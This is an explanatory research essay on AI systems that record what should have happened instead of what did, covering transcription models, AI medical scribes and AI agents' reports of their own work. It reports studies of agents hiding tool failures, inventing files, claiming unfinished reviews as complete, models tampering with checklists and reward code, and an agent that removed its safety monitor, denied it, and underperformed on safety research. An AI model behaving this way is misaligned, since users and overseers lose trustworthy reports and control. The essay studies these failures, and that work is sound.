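If an archive counts every error equally, the instruction would reduce total errors with Qwen3-VL-4B only if more than about 38% of the archive's pages had this many misspellings, and with Qwen3.5-4B only if more than about 20% did. A historian might still prefer the instruction for a collection with far fewer such pages, because she is much less likely to notice a corrected spelling than an ordinary misreading.

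### Historical documents

The misspellings in FaithC4 are artificial, but models also correct real ones. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran text-recognition systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. They instructed the models to preserve the original spelling, but Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, while leaving the misspelling "permamentes" unchanged. They give examples rather than a rate, but the inconsistency is still a problem, because a reader can't tell from a correct or incorrect spelling in the transcript how the word was spelled in the original.

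Some models also added names to lists of people. No norm calls for those names, so the models invented them. In an archive that human rights investigators use, invented names could do more damage than any corrected spelling. Yet these models scored best on the usual measure, the share of characters transcribed wrongly. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median error rate of 1.7% per page, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional program. An archive that chose its software by error rate alone would therefore choose a system that silently corrects text.

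*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) also reports over-correction. Entrants used language models to repair text from scans of old newspapers and books, without seeing the page. The best entry cut the error rate from 2.3% to 0.5% of characters. When the text was already accurate, the models had little to fix and were more likely to introduce errors. One entry improved more French passages than it damaged but still left the French texts with slightly more errors than before. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and the reference texts didn't keep every old letterform, so the contest would have missed some kinds of modernisation.

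### Three scribes and 565 notes

The evidence about clinical notes is much weaker, because nobody can calculate the right note the way they can calculate 37 × 9. The most detailed source is *One note in three*. Its authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They didn't use Composo's products to measure the errors. They published their prompts and findings, but not the scribes' names or the text of the notes.

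They ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some acted or simulated and others that they had scripted. This produced 565 notes, because one product wrote two notes for nearly every consultation. An AI model then searched each note for errors twelve times, usually for one type of error at a time. Two models from different developers tried to refute each important possible error, and a third model settled their disagreements. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained after this review, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them.

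A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. This suggests that few of the findings were false alarms, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When one of its models judged the same candidate errors by the standard of an informal read before signing, the figure was 96.5%. *One note in three* treats neither as the true rate. It also includes no notes by human doctors, so it can't show whether the scribes do better or worse than they do.

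### Which way the errors lean

If scribes' errors lean toward what should have happened, most of them should make doctors look more compliant than they were. *One note in three* didn't test this, but it sorts most of its findings into 17 clusters, six of which are relevant.

| Cluster | Findings | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C | The doctor looks… |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings after remote consultations | 42 | 0 | 11 | 31 | more compliant |
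| Planned tests written up as done | 32 | 4 | 15 | 13 | more compliant |
| Counselling not given, or history not asked | 20 | 0 | 11 | 9 | more compliant |
| The doctor's stated diagnosis left out | 53 | 53 | 0 | 0 | less compliant |
| Urgent safety advice turned into routine follow-up | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | less compliant |
| Allergies and medicines left out or wrong | 111 | 19 | 40 | 52 | either |

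These are counts of findings, not distinct errors, because several searches could catch the same error. By one estimate, the 618 findings come from about 265 distinct errors. The 42 examination findings come from about 13 errors in 10 consultations.

Some individual cases look very much like correction toward a norm. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. In another consultation, the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the previous doctor had explained them.

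Other cases go the opposite way, and the note hides something the doctor did right. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but Scribe A's note included the advice that followed and left out the diagnosis. Another doctor warned that sudden weight gain should prompt an urgent call, but the note attached sudden weight gain to the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

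The direction also differs by product. In the first five clusters, Scribe A has 4 findings that make the doctor look more compliant and 59 that make her look less so. Scribes B and C together have 90 and 4. The allergy cluster makes it doubtful that B and C bend notes toward the norm overall. It is the largest cluster, and in many of its findings the doctor asked about allergies but the note left out the answer. If all 92 allergy findings for B and C were of that kind, the two products would have 90 findings that make the doctor look more compliant and 96 that make her look less so. Some aren't, since B also invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer was inaudible. The published counts don't allow an exact split.

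The reviewers' method also affects the balance. They upheld 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of those for omissions and 4.5% of those for plans written up as done, partly because it is easier to prove that a statement is absent from a transcript than that a missing fact belonged in the note. A different panel would have found a different lean in the same notes. Omissions, which can hide a doctor's good work as easily as a lapse, made up 23.1% of the findings in this census, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits that it reviews.

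Even the invented examinations have another possible explanation. The patient with the rash presumably described it over the telephone, and if the scribe's template has an examination section, the model may have put the description there to avoid leaving it blank. Either way, the record is silently corrected and the next doctor is equally misled. But changing the template would fix the problem only if the scribe is filling empty sections, not if it is following clinical norms.

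### An experiment that could tell the difference

The evidence on transcription supports the conclusion that many models silently correct what they read, at least on clean pages, and do so more often than their ordinary mistakes can explain. For clinical notes, the census establishes that AI scribes sometimes record a step as done when nobody did it, but only suggests that they tend to err in this direction. To test for that tendency, researchers would need pairs of consultations that differ only in whether the doctor followed the guideline.

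Actors could record a diabetes review twice from the same script, except that in only one version does the doctor examine the patient's feet and describe what she finds. Researchers would count how often each AI scribe's unedited drafts report an examination that didn't happen or leave out one that did.

This still wouldn't separate following a norm from a general habit of inventing things. For that, the researchers would need the equivalent of the handwritten triangle, such as a visit for earache in which the doctor also doesn't examine the feet, but where nobody would expect her to. The scribe should use the same note template for both visits, so that an empty line for the feet can't explain the difference. If the draft contained an invented foot examination after 5% of the diabetes reviews and 1% of the earache visits, the norm would account for the extra four percentage points. To have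 an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the researchers would need about 280 separate visits of each type, several times as many as the census used.

The researchers should also vary whether the doctor mentions the deviation. In some recordings she would never mention the feet, and in others she would say there was no time to look at them today. If she never mentions them, the scribe may report a normal examination on the assumption that she did one without comment. That assumption can't excuse the same report when she has said she didn't examine them.

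Finally, tests should include a norm that forbids something. For example, guidelines tell doctors not to prescribe antibiotics for a common cold, but some do anyway. A scribe that only tends to add standard phrases would still record the prescription, but one that bends notes toward the guideline might omit it or invent a bacterial infection to justify it.

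## Why models do it, and how far it resembles sycophancy and reward hacking

Suppose an AI scribe writes "feet examined, normal" after a visit in which nobody looked at the feet. It may have written the line because that is what usually comes next in a note of this kind. Training may have pushed the model toward accounts in which people do what they should. Or the developer may have graded practice notes for completeness and seldom noticed a false entry. The right fix depends on the cause, because a better grading scheme won't help much if the model picked up the habit from ordinary text.

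The most relevant experiments involve an invented hobby, bargaining games and job candidates. None of them tests record-keeping, so they can only suggest possible causes of silent correction by an AI that keeps records.

### Prediction: text usually describes things done properly

A language model begins as a *base model*, which learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. If most notes of diabetes reviews report a foot examination, the model will tend to predict one in the next note too. Few doctors record that they forgot the examination, even if many forget it, so the notes make doctors look more careful than they are.

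Programs without this training rarely correct what they read. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also gave false equations to four handwriting-recognition programs that had never trained on large amounts of text. In 1,600 readings, the programs corrected an equation 3 times. Ordinary misreading would produce one or two such corrections, though the test could have missed a moderate effect.

A language prior favours what is common, whether or not it is good. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. In some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner", the model still made the nurse a woman. No norm requires that, but most text about nurses is about women. In clinical notes, the common entry is usually also the proper one, so we can't tell from a false foot line whether the model wrote it because it is common or because it is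 proper.

In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025, first online 2024) used an invented hobby called glubbing to separate the two. They gave GPT-4 a hundred people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, with a grade from A+ to D- for each. Grades rose with hours in one version, fell with hours in another, and peaked near 45 hours in a third. They ran each version a hundred times, asking the model to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to report the average.

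| Which hours earned the best grades | Average the model reported | Number the model picked (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The model reported the average correctly in every version, so it hadn't misread the list. But its picks moved toward the better grades, and much further when fewer hours were better. They didn't move significantly when the list had random grades or none, and instructions meant to remove the bias didn't work. Still, someone who sees a list of grades and has to "pick" a number might reasonably pick a good one. That explanation fits a scribe's task less well, because a scribe isn't asked to choose a result.

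The researchers then tried 500 real topics, such as how much television people watch. In separate conversations, they asked GPT-4 for the average, for the ideal, and simply for "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". For 444 topics, the answers were usable and the average differed from the ideal. On 304 of these (68%), the answer to the third question fell on the ideal side of the average.

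Part of this could happen without any pull toward an ideal. If a few drivers honk constantly and most hardly ever do, the typical driver honks less than the average, and less honking is also the ideal. That doesn't explain the glubbing result, because those hours came from a symmetrical distribution.

In a medical version, the model played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which was nearly always a faster recovery. The patients didn't exist, so the model had to guess, whereas a scribe has a recording to check. The experiment is most like a visit whose recording contains nothing about feet.

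Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared five base models from Meta's Llama family with versions that Meta had trained further for chat. Between 54% and 73% of the base models' answers fell on the ideal side, and only the 54% was too close to half to count as a shift. The chat versions ranged from 61% to 78%, and each scored higher than its own base model. So the pull toward the ideal seems to begin when a model learns to predict text and to grow in later training, although the researchers acknowledge that its origin needs more study.

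Poor sampling may also cause some of the distance between the average and the pick. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe a spread of values well but can't reproduce it when they give one value at a time. This could explain why picks cluster in the wrong place, but not why GPT-4's picks moved down when low numbers had good grades and up when high numbers did.

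### Preference training: answers that people approve of

After building a base model, developers usually train it on good example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then on people's choices between pairs of answers (*preference training*). A rater comparing two notes about a visit they didn't see may well prefer the one with every section filled in.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their *aligned* versions, which had gone through this later training. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games, such as whether to accept an offer or buy from a seller who might be lying. The study measured how well the probability each model gave to each choice tracked what people did. It compared each pair on one type of game at a time, leaving out pairs that gave unusable or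 very poor predictions. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of the 235 comparisons.

| What the models predicted | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Two classic games, played ten times in a row | 81 | 13 |
| Classic games, played once | 14 | 57 |
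| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The last two rows, which aren't part of the 235, reverse the result, as does the opening round of the longer games. In bargaining, aligned models won that round by 61 to 32, and base models won the later rounds by 82 to 4. People who have been playing against each other for a while retaliate and return favours. In a single round they play closer to the textbook solution, and the aligned models' predictions were also closer to it than the base models' were. If the later training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse at everything.

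Like the scribe that always writes "examined", the aligned models did better only when people behaved more or less as they were supposed to. Instructions didn't remove this bias toward proper behaviour. When Shapira and colleagues assigned the models a selfish persona, base models still beat aligned ones in 100 of 106 comparisons.

The study can't show that people's preferences caused the tilt, because most of the aligned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. It covers only models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the participants' opponents were language models, and the participants usually didn't know this.

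*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that directly tests whether models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications and different backgrounds, such as two applicants for a technician's job. They asked six models who was likely to be chosen and who should be. They counted equal treatment as the right answer to "should", but because discrimination exists, a model that describes the world will often predict an unequal outcome. Their score is the share of equal answers to "should" minus the share of equal answers to "likely".

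Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal answers to 79% of the "should" questions and about 24% of the "likely" ones, for a score of +0.55. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. When the candidates differed in race, GPT-5.5 predicted different outcomes in only 2% of scenarios, so when asked what would happen, it nearly always answered as if asked what should happen.

Some of that gap comes from the prompts. In hiring and housing, the "should" question required the model to select one candidate, and without that requirement GPT-5.5 scored +0.02. Removing one word, such as "likely", from a simpler prompt changed a model's score by as much as 0.46. A model may also give an equal answer to the "likely" question out of caution about predicting discrimination. Even so, the Claude results show that a model can give a strong answer about what should happen and a different one about what does, so developers don't have to accept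 silent correction to get a model with good values.

### Reward: when a false "done" pays

A developer may also train a scribe against a score. Suppose a grader of practice notes gives *g* points for a completed foot section and none for a blank. If the entry is false, the grader catches it with probability *p* and takes off *c* points. A false entry then earns *g* − *pc* points on average, so it pays whenever

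*g* > *pc*.

With *g* = 1, *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 10, the average penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The false entry therefore earns half a point more on average than the blank, even though the penalty is ten times the prize. The developer could remove this advantage by catching 10% of false entries instead of 5%, or by deducting 20 points instead of 10. Awarding 0.6 points for "not stated in the recording" would also make that answer score higher than the false entry, without better detection.

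The scribe doesn't have to do this sum, because training makes whatever scores well more likely. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the size of the change. In the ideal case, training that rewards a model while holding it close to its starting point gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*),

where *r* is the reward for a piece of text and *β* sets how strongly the training resists change. Suppose the model would at first write the false line after 20% of visits without a foot examination and leave a blank after the rest, and that *β* is 0.5. With the points above, the results depend on the grader like this:

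| Share of false lines the grader catches | Average points for a false line | False lines after training (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 65% |
| 5% | +0.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | −1 | 3% |

When the grader catches 10% of false lines, a false line earns no more reward on average than a true one, but the scribe still writes it as often as it did before the training. The grader would have to catch about 22.5% of false lines to bring that rate down to 2%. The formula also combines the causes of the behavior, because the old probability reflects the habit learned from prediction, and the reward reflects raters' preferences and the rules of the grading scheme.

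A grader that penalizes only entries found to be false leaves another loophole. In the earlier example of 1,000 diabetes reviews, a scribe that wrote "examined" whenever the recording was silent would be wrong only 22% of the time, so its average penalty would drop from 0.5 points to about 0.11. The grader would then have to catch 46% of the false entries before guessing stopped raising the scribe's score. Penalizing every entry that the recording doesn't support would work better. It is also easier, because the grader can check entries against the transcript without finding out what happened in the room.

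The inequality shows that a heavy penalty is no safeguard if the grader rarely applies it. The numbers are invented, though, and aren't evidence that any company trains its scribe this way.

### Is it sycophancy?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what its audience wants to hear rather than what is accurate. A false foot line would count as sycophancy if the scribe wrote it because the doctor, or the manager who reads her notes, likes to see a complete examination.

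Researchers have mostly blamed sycophancy on preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the answers that earn a high reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that preference training can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in people's comparisons.

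Recent measurements suggest that much of sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning may matter more. In all three models, the four training datasets that most strongly activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning.

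Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, split sycophancy into two behaviours and tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept it. Every version with later training dropped correct answers more readily than its base model did.

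The two papers' results for base models conflict. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Users in that test pushed back up to four times, and their later objections included justifications and citations, whereas users in Yao and colleagues' test only expressed doubt. A base model may well follow an argument in the text but not give way to displeasure alone.

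A scribe usually drafts its note before anyone can object, so deferring to a claim in the prompt is more relevant here than giving way to an objection. A clinic's template that already reads "Feet: examined, normal" makes such a claim. If scribes behave as base models do, the template could make a model more likely to write the default text even without preference training.

### Is it reward hacking?

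*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the people who chose it wanted. A scribe that fills in the foot section to earn points for completeness would be reward hacking, because the developer wanted complete notes of real examinations.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which models falsified a record. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with rewards that the models could exploit. The early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics. In a later task, a model could earn reward by marking unfinished jobs on a checklist as done. Training on the early tasks made models more likely to exploit the later ones, and some altered the checklist. A few models trained on the whole series also rewrote the code that calculated their reward. Training the models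 not to exploit the early tasks reduced the later tampering but didn't end it.

The researchers designed these tasks to be exploitable, and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current scribes. But the experiment shows that the same training can produce both flattery and falsified records. AI agents have since also reported unfinished work as finished outside such experiments.

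Sycophancy, reward hacking, and false record-keeping differ in whose approval or which score they serve, in what the model represents about the truth, and in what would stop them.

| | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Silent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the false text serves | The approval of a reader | A score from a grader | Either of these, or only a habit of prediction |
| Does the model represent the truth? | Often: it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one | Often: it has a log showing that the job isn't done | Sometimes: it may read a digit correctly on its own and then correct it in a sum |
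| What should remove it | Hiding or reversing the reader's wishes | Changing the score and training again | Depends on the cause |

We say a model "represents the truth" if it contains the information in a form that can produce a right answer. GPT-4 passed this test with glubbing, since it gave the correct average when asked. A scribe that had just written a false line about a foot examination would pass if it correctly answered "Does the recording mention a foot examination?" about the same visit.

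### The reporter problem

Even if a model represents what happened, training may not make the model report it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The AI may represent the theft internally even though the people see nothing wrong.

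So the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer. A reporter would do well in training if it put the AI's own information into words, but also if it worked out what a person watching the camera would believe and said that. Both methods give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth, so the developers can't tell from training which one the reporter uses. The answers differ when the footage is misleading, which is when people most need the reporter.

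A scribe's developer might face the same problem if it trained the scribe on notes that doctors had corrected and signed. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 such notes, the doctor wrongly remembers examining the feet because she nearly always examines them. A scribe that follows the recording will lose points in those 20 cases because its note differs from the signed one, while a scribe that predicts what the doctor believes will lose none. These mistakes therefore favour the less accurate scribe, and adding more notes of the same kind won't help.

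The developer could stage visits with a camera in the room and grade the scribe against the film. That would catch a scribe that repeats doctors' false memories. But the scribe might then learn to write what someone watching the film would believe, which could still be wrong where the film is misleading.

Predicting what the doctor believes isn't quite sycophancy, because her beliefs can differ from her wishes. If she wrongly thinks she skipped the foot exam, a scribe that predicts her beliefs will write "not examined", although she would much prefer the note to say she did it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a theoretical argument about what training could produce, and nobody has shown that a scribe does this.

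### The case that the likeness is superficial

All three failures produce text that looks better than the facts, but they may have nothing else in common. Models correct sums when transcribing, even though the person asking has expressed no preference about the answer. Base models, which have not been trained to win approval, already lean toward the ideal. In the census of three scribes, one product left out the doctor's diagnosis in 53 findings, an omission unlikely to please the doctor.

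None of this evidence is decisive. The transcription models had all received later training, which could have taught them that people like correct sums even when nobody says so. The missing diagnoses show only that one product had some problem besides flattery. The evidence from base models is the most interesting, but base models also defer to claims in the prompt, so it doesn't cleanly separate silent correction from sycophancy.

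Learning to predict text would explain both behaviors. In ordinary text, a diabetes review usually includes a foot examination, and a person who says "I think the answer is B" is often right, or at least often meets with agreement. A model that has learned these patterns will sometimes record an examination that didn't happen and sometimes agree with a wrong answer, without seeking approval in either case. The resemblance to sycophancy would then be real, because both behaviors would come from how models learn from text. Reward hacking is different, since a model can't learn to exploit a score before it has trained on one.

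### Tests that would tell the causes apart

Researchers could reuse the staged diabetes reviews proposed earlier, taking only those without a foot examination, and run the same recordings under different conditions.

They could first vary the reader's wishes. One version of the scribe's instructions would say that the manager is really hoping to see a foot examination in the note, and another that she is really hoping to find a missed one. Yao and colleagues used a similar prompt: "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B." It expresses a wish but gives no reason to think B is true. An instruction such as "this doctor always examines feet" would make the test ambiguous, because a scribe that followed it might only be weighing evidence. A third version should mention foot examinations without any wish, to check whether the mention alone leads the scribe to record one.

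Counting changed notes could miss a real effect. Yao and colleagues measure the *gap* between two answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Their *push* is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks that gap. Suppose a scribe gives "not stated" a probability of 80% and "examined" 20%, and the manager's hope changes these to 60% and 40%. The gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the push is 0.98. The scribe's most likely entry is still "not stated", but the gap has shrunk by 70%. If a vendor doesn't reveal the probabilities, researchers can estimate them by running each recording many times.

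Next, researchers could vary the grading. They could tell a scribe that has already been trained that someone will score its notes for completeness, and see whether it responds to that information. It would be more informative to train two copies of one model, giving one copy points for filling in sections and the other the same points whether or not it fills them in.

Finally, they could remove both influences by giving the transcript to a base model, which has had no graded training, without mentioning a reader. Shapira and colleagues found that base models gave usable answers only when the prompt had a clear structure, so researchers would have to supply some sample notes. Some of these would need to leave out the foot examination, or the model would learn from them to add one.

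| If the cause is… | Reader hopes to find a missed examination | Training gives no points for filled sections | Base model with no reader or grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's approval | Fewer false lines | About the same | Few |
| The grader's score | About the same | Fewer false lines | Few |
| Prediction | About the same | About the same | About as many |

The results may well be mixed. Suppose the ordinary scribe writes a false foot line after 12% of visits, the copy graded without points for filled sections does so after 5%, and the base model after 4%. Grading would then account for most of the false lines, but fixing it would still leave a false line after one in every 20 visits.

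Even if the base model writes false lines, approval and reward may still have played a part, through the people whose writing it learned from. Its training data probably include notes that doctors padded because payment rules rewarded padding, and a model can learn to imitate such notes by prediction alone.

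## When an AI agent reports on its own work

An AI agent that reports on a finished job is recording how well it followed the user's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to run 50 tests on a program, and the agent runs 42 but writes "all 50 tests pass". The agent has recorded what should have happened instead of what did, as in the note "feet examined, normal".

An agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or running a test. The program logs each request and its result, then passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request. When the job ends, the model writes a message to the user as it does all its text, by predicting what comes next. No step copies the message from the log or compares the two.

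An agent's log is a much better source for checking a report than a medical scribe's audio. A doctor can examine a foot in silence, but an agent normally can't open a file without leaving a log entry. Many statements in an agent's report are therefore easy to check, but users who delegate a job to save time seldom read the log. They rely on the report, and another agent that continues the job later may do the same.

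### Broken tools and missing files

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. The idea of "upward" deception comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses. Each agent had to find something in a file or download a document, but the researchers had broken or removed a tool, or chosen a file that didn't contain the answer or didn't exist. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie.

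Another model judged the final answers. It counted an agent as honest if the agent mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer came from.

| What the researchers arranged | What counted as hiding it | Average for 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool fails | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answering as if the file contained it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
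| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | Using the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not mentioning that the download failed | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The document doesn't exist online | Not mentioning that the document is missing | About 60% | 0–82.5% |

In one task, an agent looked for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. The log contains "Dose found: None", but the agent chose a dose anyway and gave a plausible explanation for it. Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it. Agents passed off an invented file as real in about 22% of the tasks where they had no download tool and 45% of those where the document didn't exist.

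Guo and colleagues tried to reduce this in three of the models by telling them not to guess or simulate results and to report problems promptly. On the file-reading tasks, the rate of hidden failures fell from 63.8% to 25% for one model, from 83.3% to 50% for another and from 77.5% to 30% for the third.

Many tasks had required an answer chosen from several options, and removing that requirement also lowered the rates, by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. An agent given a multiple-choice question with no option for "I couldn't open the file" is in much the same position as a scribe whose template has a line for the feet. Shortening the job to the download alone made two of the models noticeably more likely to report a failed download, but didn't reduce the number of invented files.

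These percentages describe what agents do after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary reports are false. If tools failed in 20 of 1,000 jobs and agents hid 60% of the failures, users would receive 992 reports of success, 12 of them false. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Jobs the agents could have finished

An agent given an impossible task has nothing good to report, so Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 newer models jobs they could complete, such as checking a payment service's code before release. Every tool worked, and the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle. The researchers used the log to check which files the agent had read. They leniently counted a whole file as read if the agent had seen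 one line that appeared nowhere else.

The agent missed at least one file entirely in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). It claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

The models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, left the gap unmentioned in 54, and admitted it in the other 20 (24%). Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25 (41%). Grok would therefore look far more honest on a test that counted only false statements, even though it admitted the gap less often.

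The false claims could hide serious problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, 76.8%, but their users had been warned and could check the remaining files.

When Smyth and colleagues also ran the jobs with an instruction to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent did not disclose this in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The main agent relies partly on summaries from its helpers, so its report can be a summary of what they summarized.

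The 67.9% figure probably overstates how often agents skip files in everyday work. The study used only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less fair to Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real programming work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checks a sample of 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers against the conversation and log that preceded each one. Of these, 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A long report can make many claims, so this doesn't mean that 37% of what agents write is false. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ at companies with private code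 and stricter procedures.

The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, a user's program kept failing because its database had no tables. The agent added code to create them and, without checking that it worked, assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

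The agents' errors mostly made jobs look finished, but this sample may overstate how strongly agents lean toward the norm. Users have little reason to challenge an agent that reports less than it did, so the sample would lean that way even if agents' errors didn't. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, avoids this problem by comparing the builders' final reports with the record whether or not anyone complained. The record contradicted nine reports, all from builders that claimed to have finished, and none of the 21 in which builders admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with agents bending their reports toward what they were told to do.

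Complaints from users show that this problem occurs outside tests, but not how often. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing people who had delegated work to them. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user was told that an agent had updated 15 files and later found it had missed one.

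That 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of jobs. Satisfied users had little reason to post, and users who believed a false report didn't know to complain about it. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which kinds of failure they had encountered, and the resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with the ranking on Reddit. The posts are therefore good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but poor evidence of how often they do.

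### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Some agents now run experiments and write complete scientific papers about them. In a benchmark called Into the Unknown, nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an AI judge's integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of individual numbers and found something other than invented results.

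They took 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions and traced each one through the agent's files. Of the numbers that lacked proper support, about four in five were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, a paper might report one model's accuracy as another's. A minority had no source in the files, but these weren't necessarily invented, because an agent can compute a number without saving it.

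A number from the wrong run may be a mix-up rather than a silent correction. If agents are just mixing up their files, the errors should make results look worse about as often as better, but the study didn't measure whether the wrong numbers tended to favour the agents. The choice of number clearly did favour the agents in InnovationEval, another evaluation that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite. Those agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. The study's 18 papers come from one benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold for other agents, such as those that write business reports.

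### Two disclosures from OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent working on one of its own programs had removed a safety monitor. The agent later denied this to the user, according to the OpenAI report quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra.

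The agent removed the monitor deliberately, having considered whether to keep it and taken a routine coding instruction as permission to remove it. The false answer is harder to interpret. It made the record match what the user would have wanted, a working monitor, but the agent might have been hiding the removal or might have lost track of it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence and acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. A single case can't show how common such denials are, but it shows that a recent model can make one during real work.

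In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This kind of failure is hard to find in a record because an agent that settles for a poor solution can describe every step truthfully, and its account will match the log. The record won't show that the agent could have done better, which someone can discover only by comparing its work with what it achieves on similar tasks.

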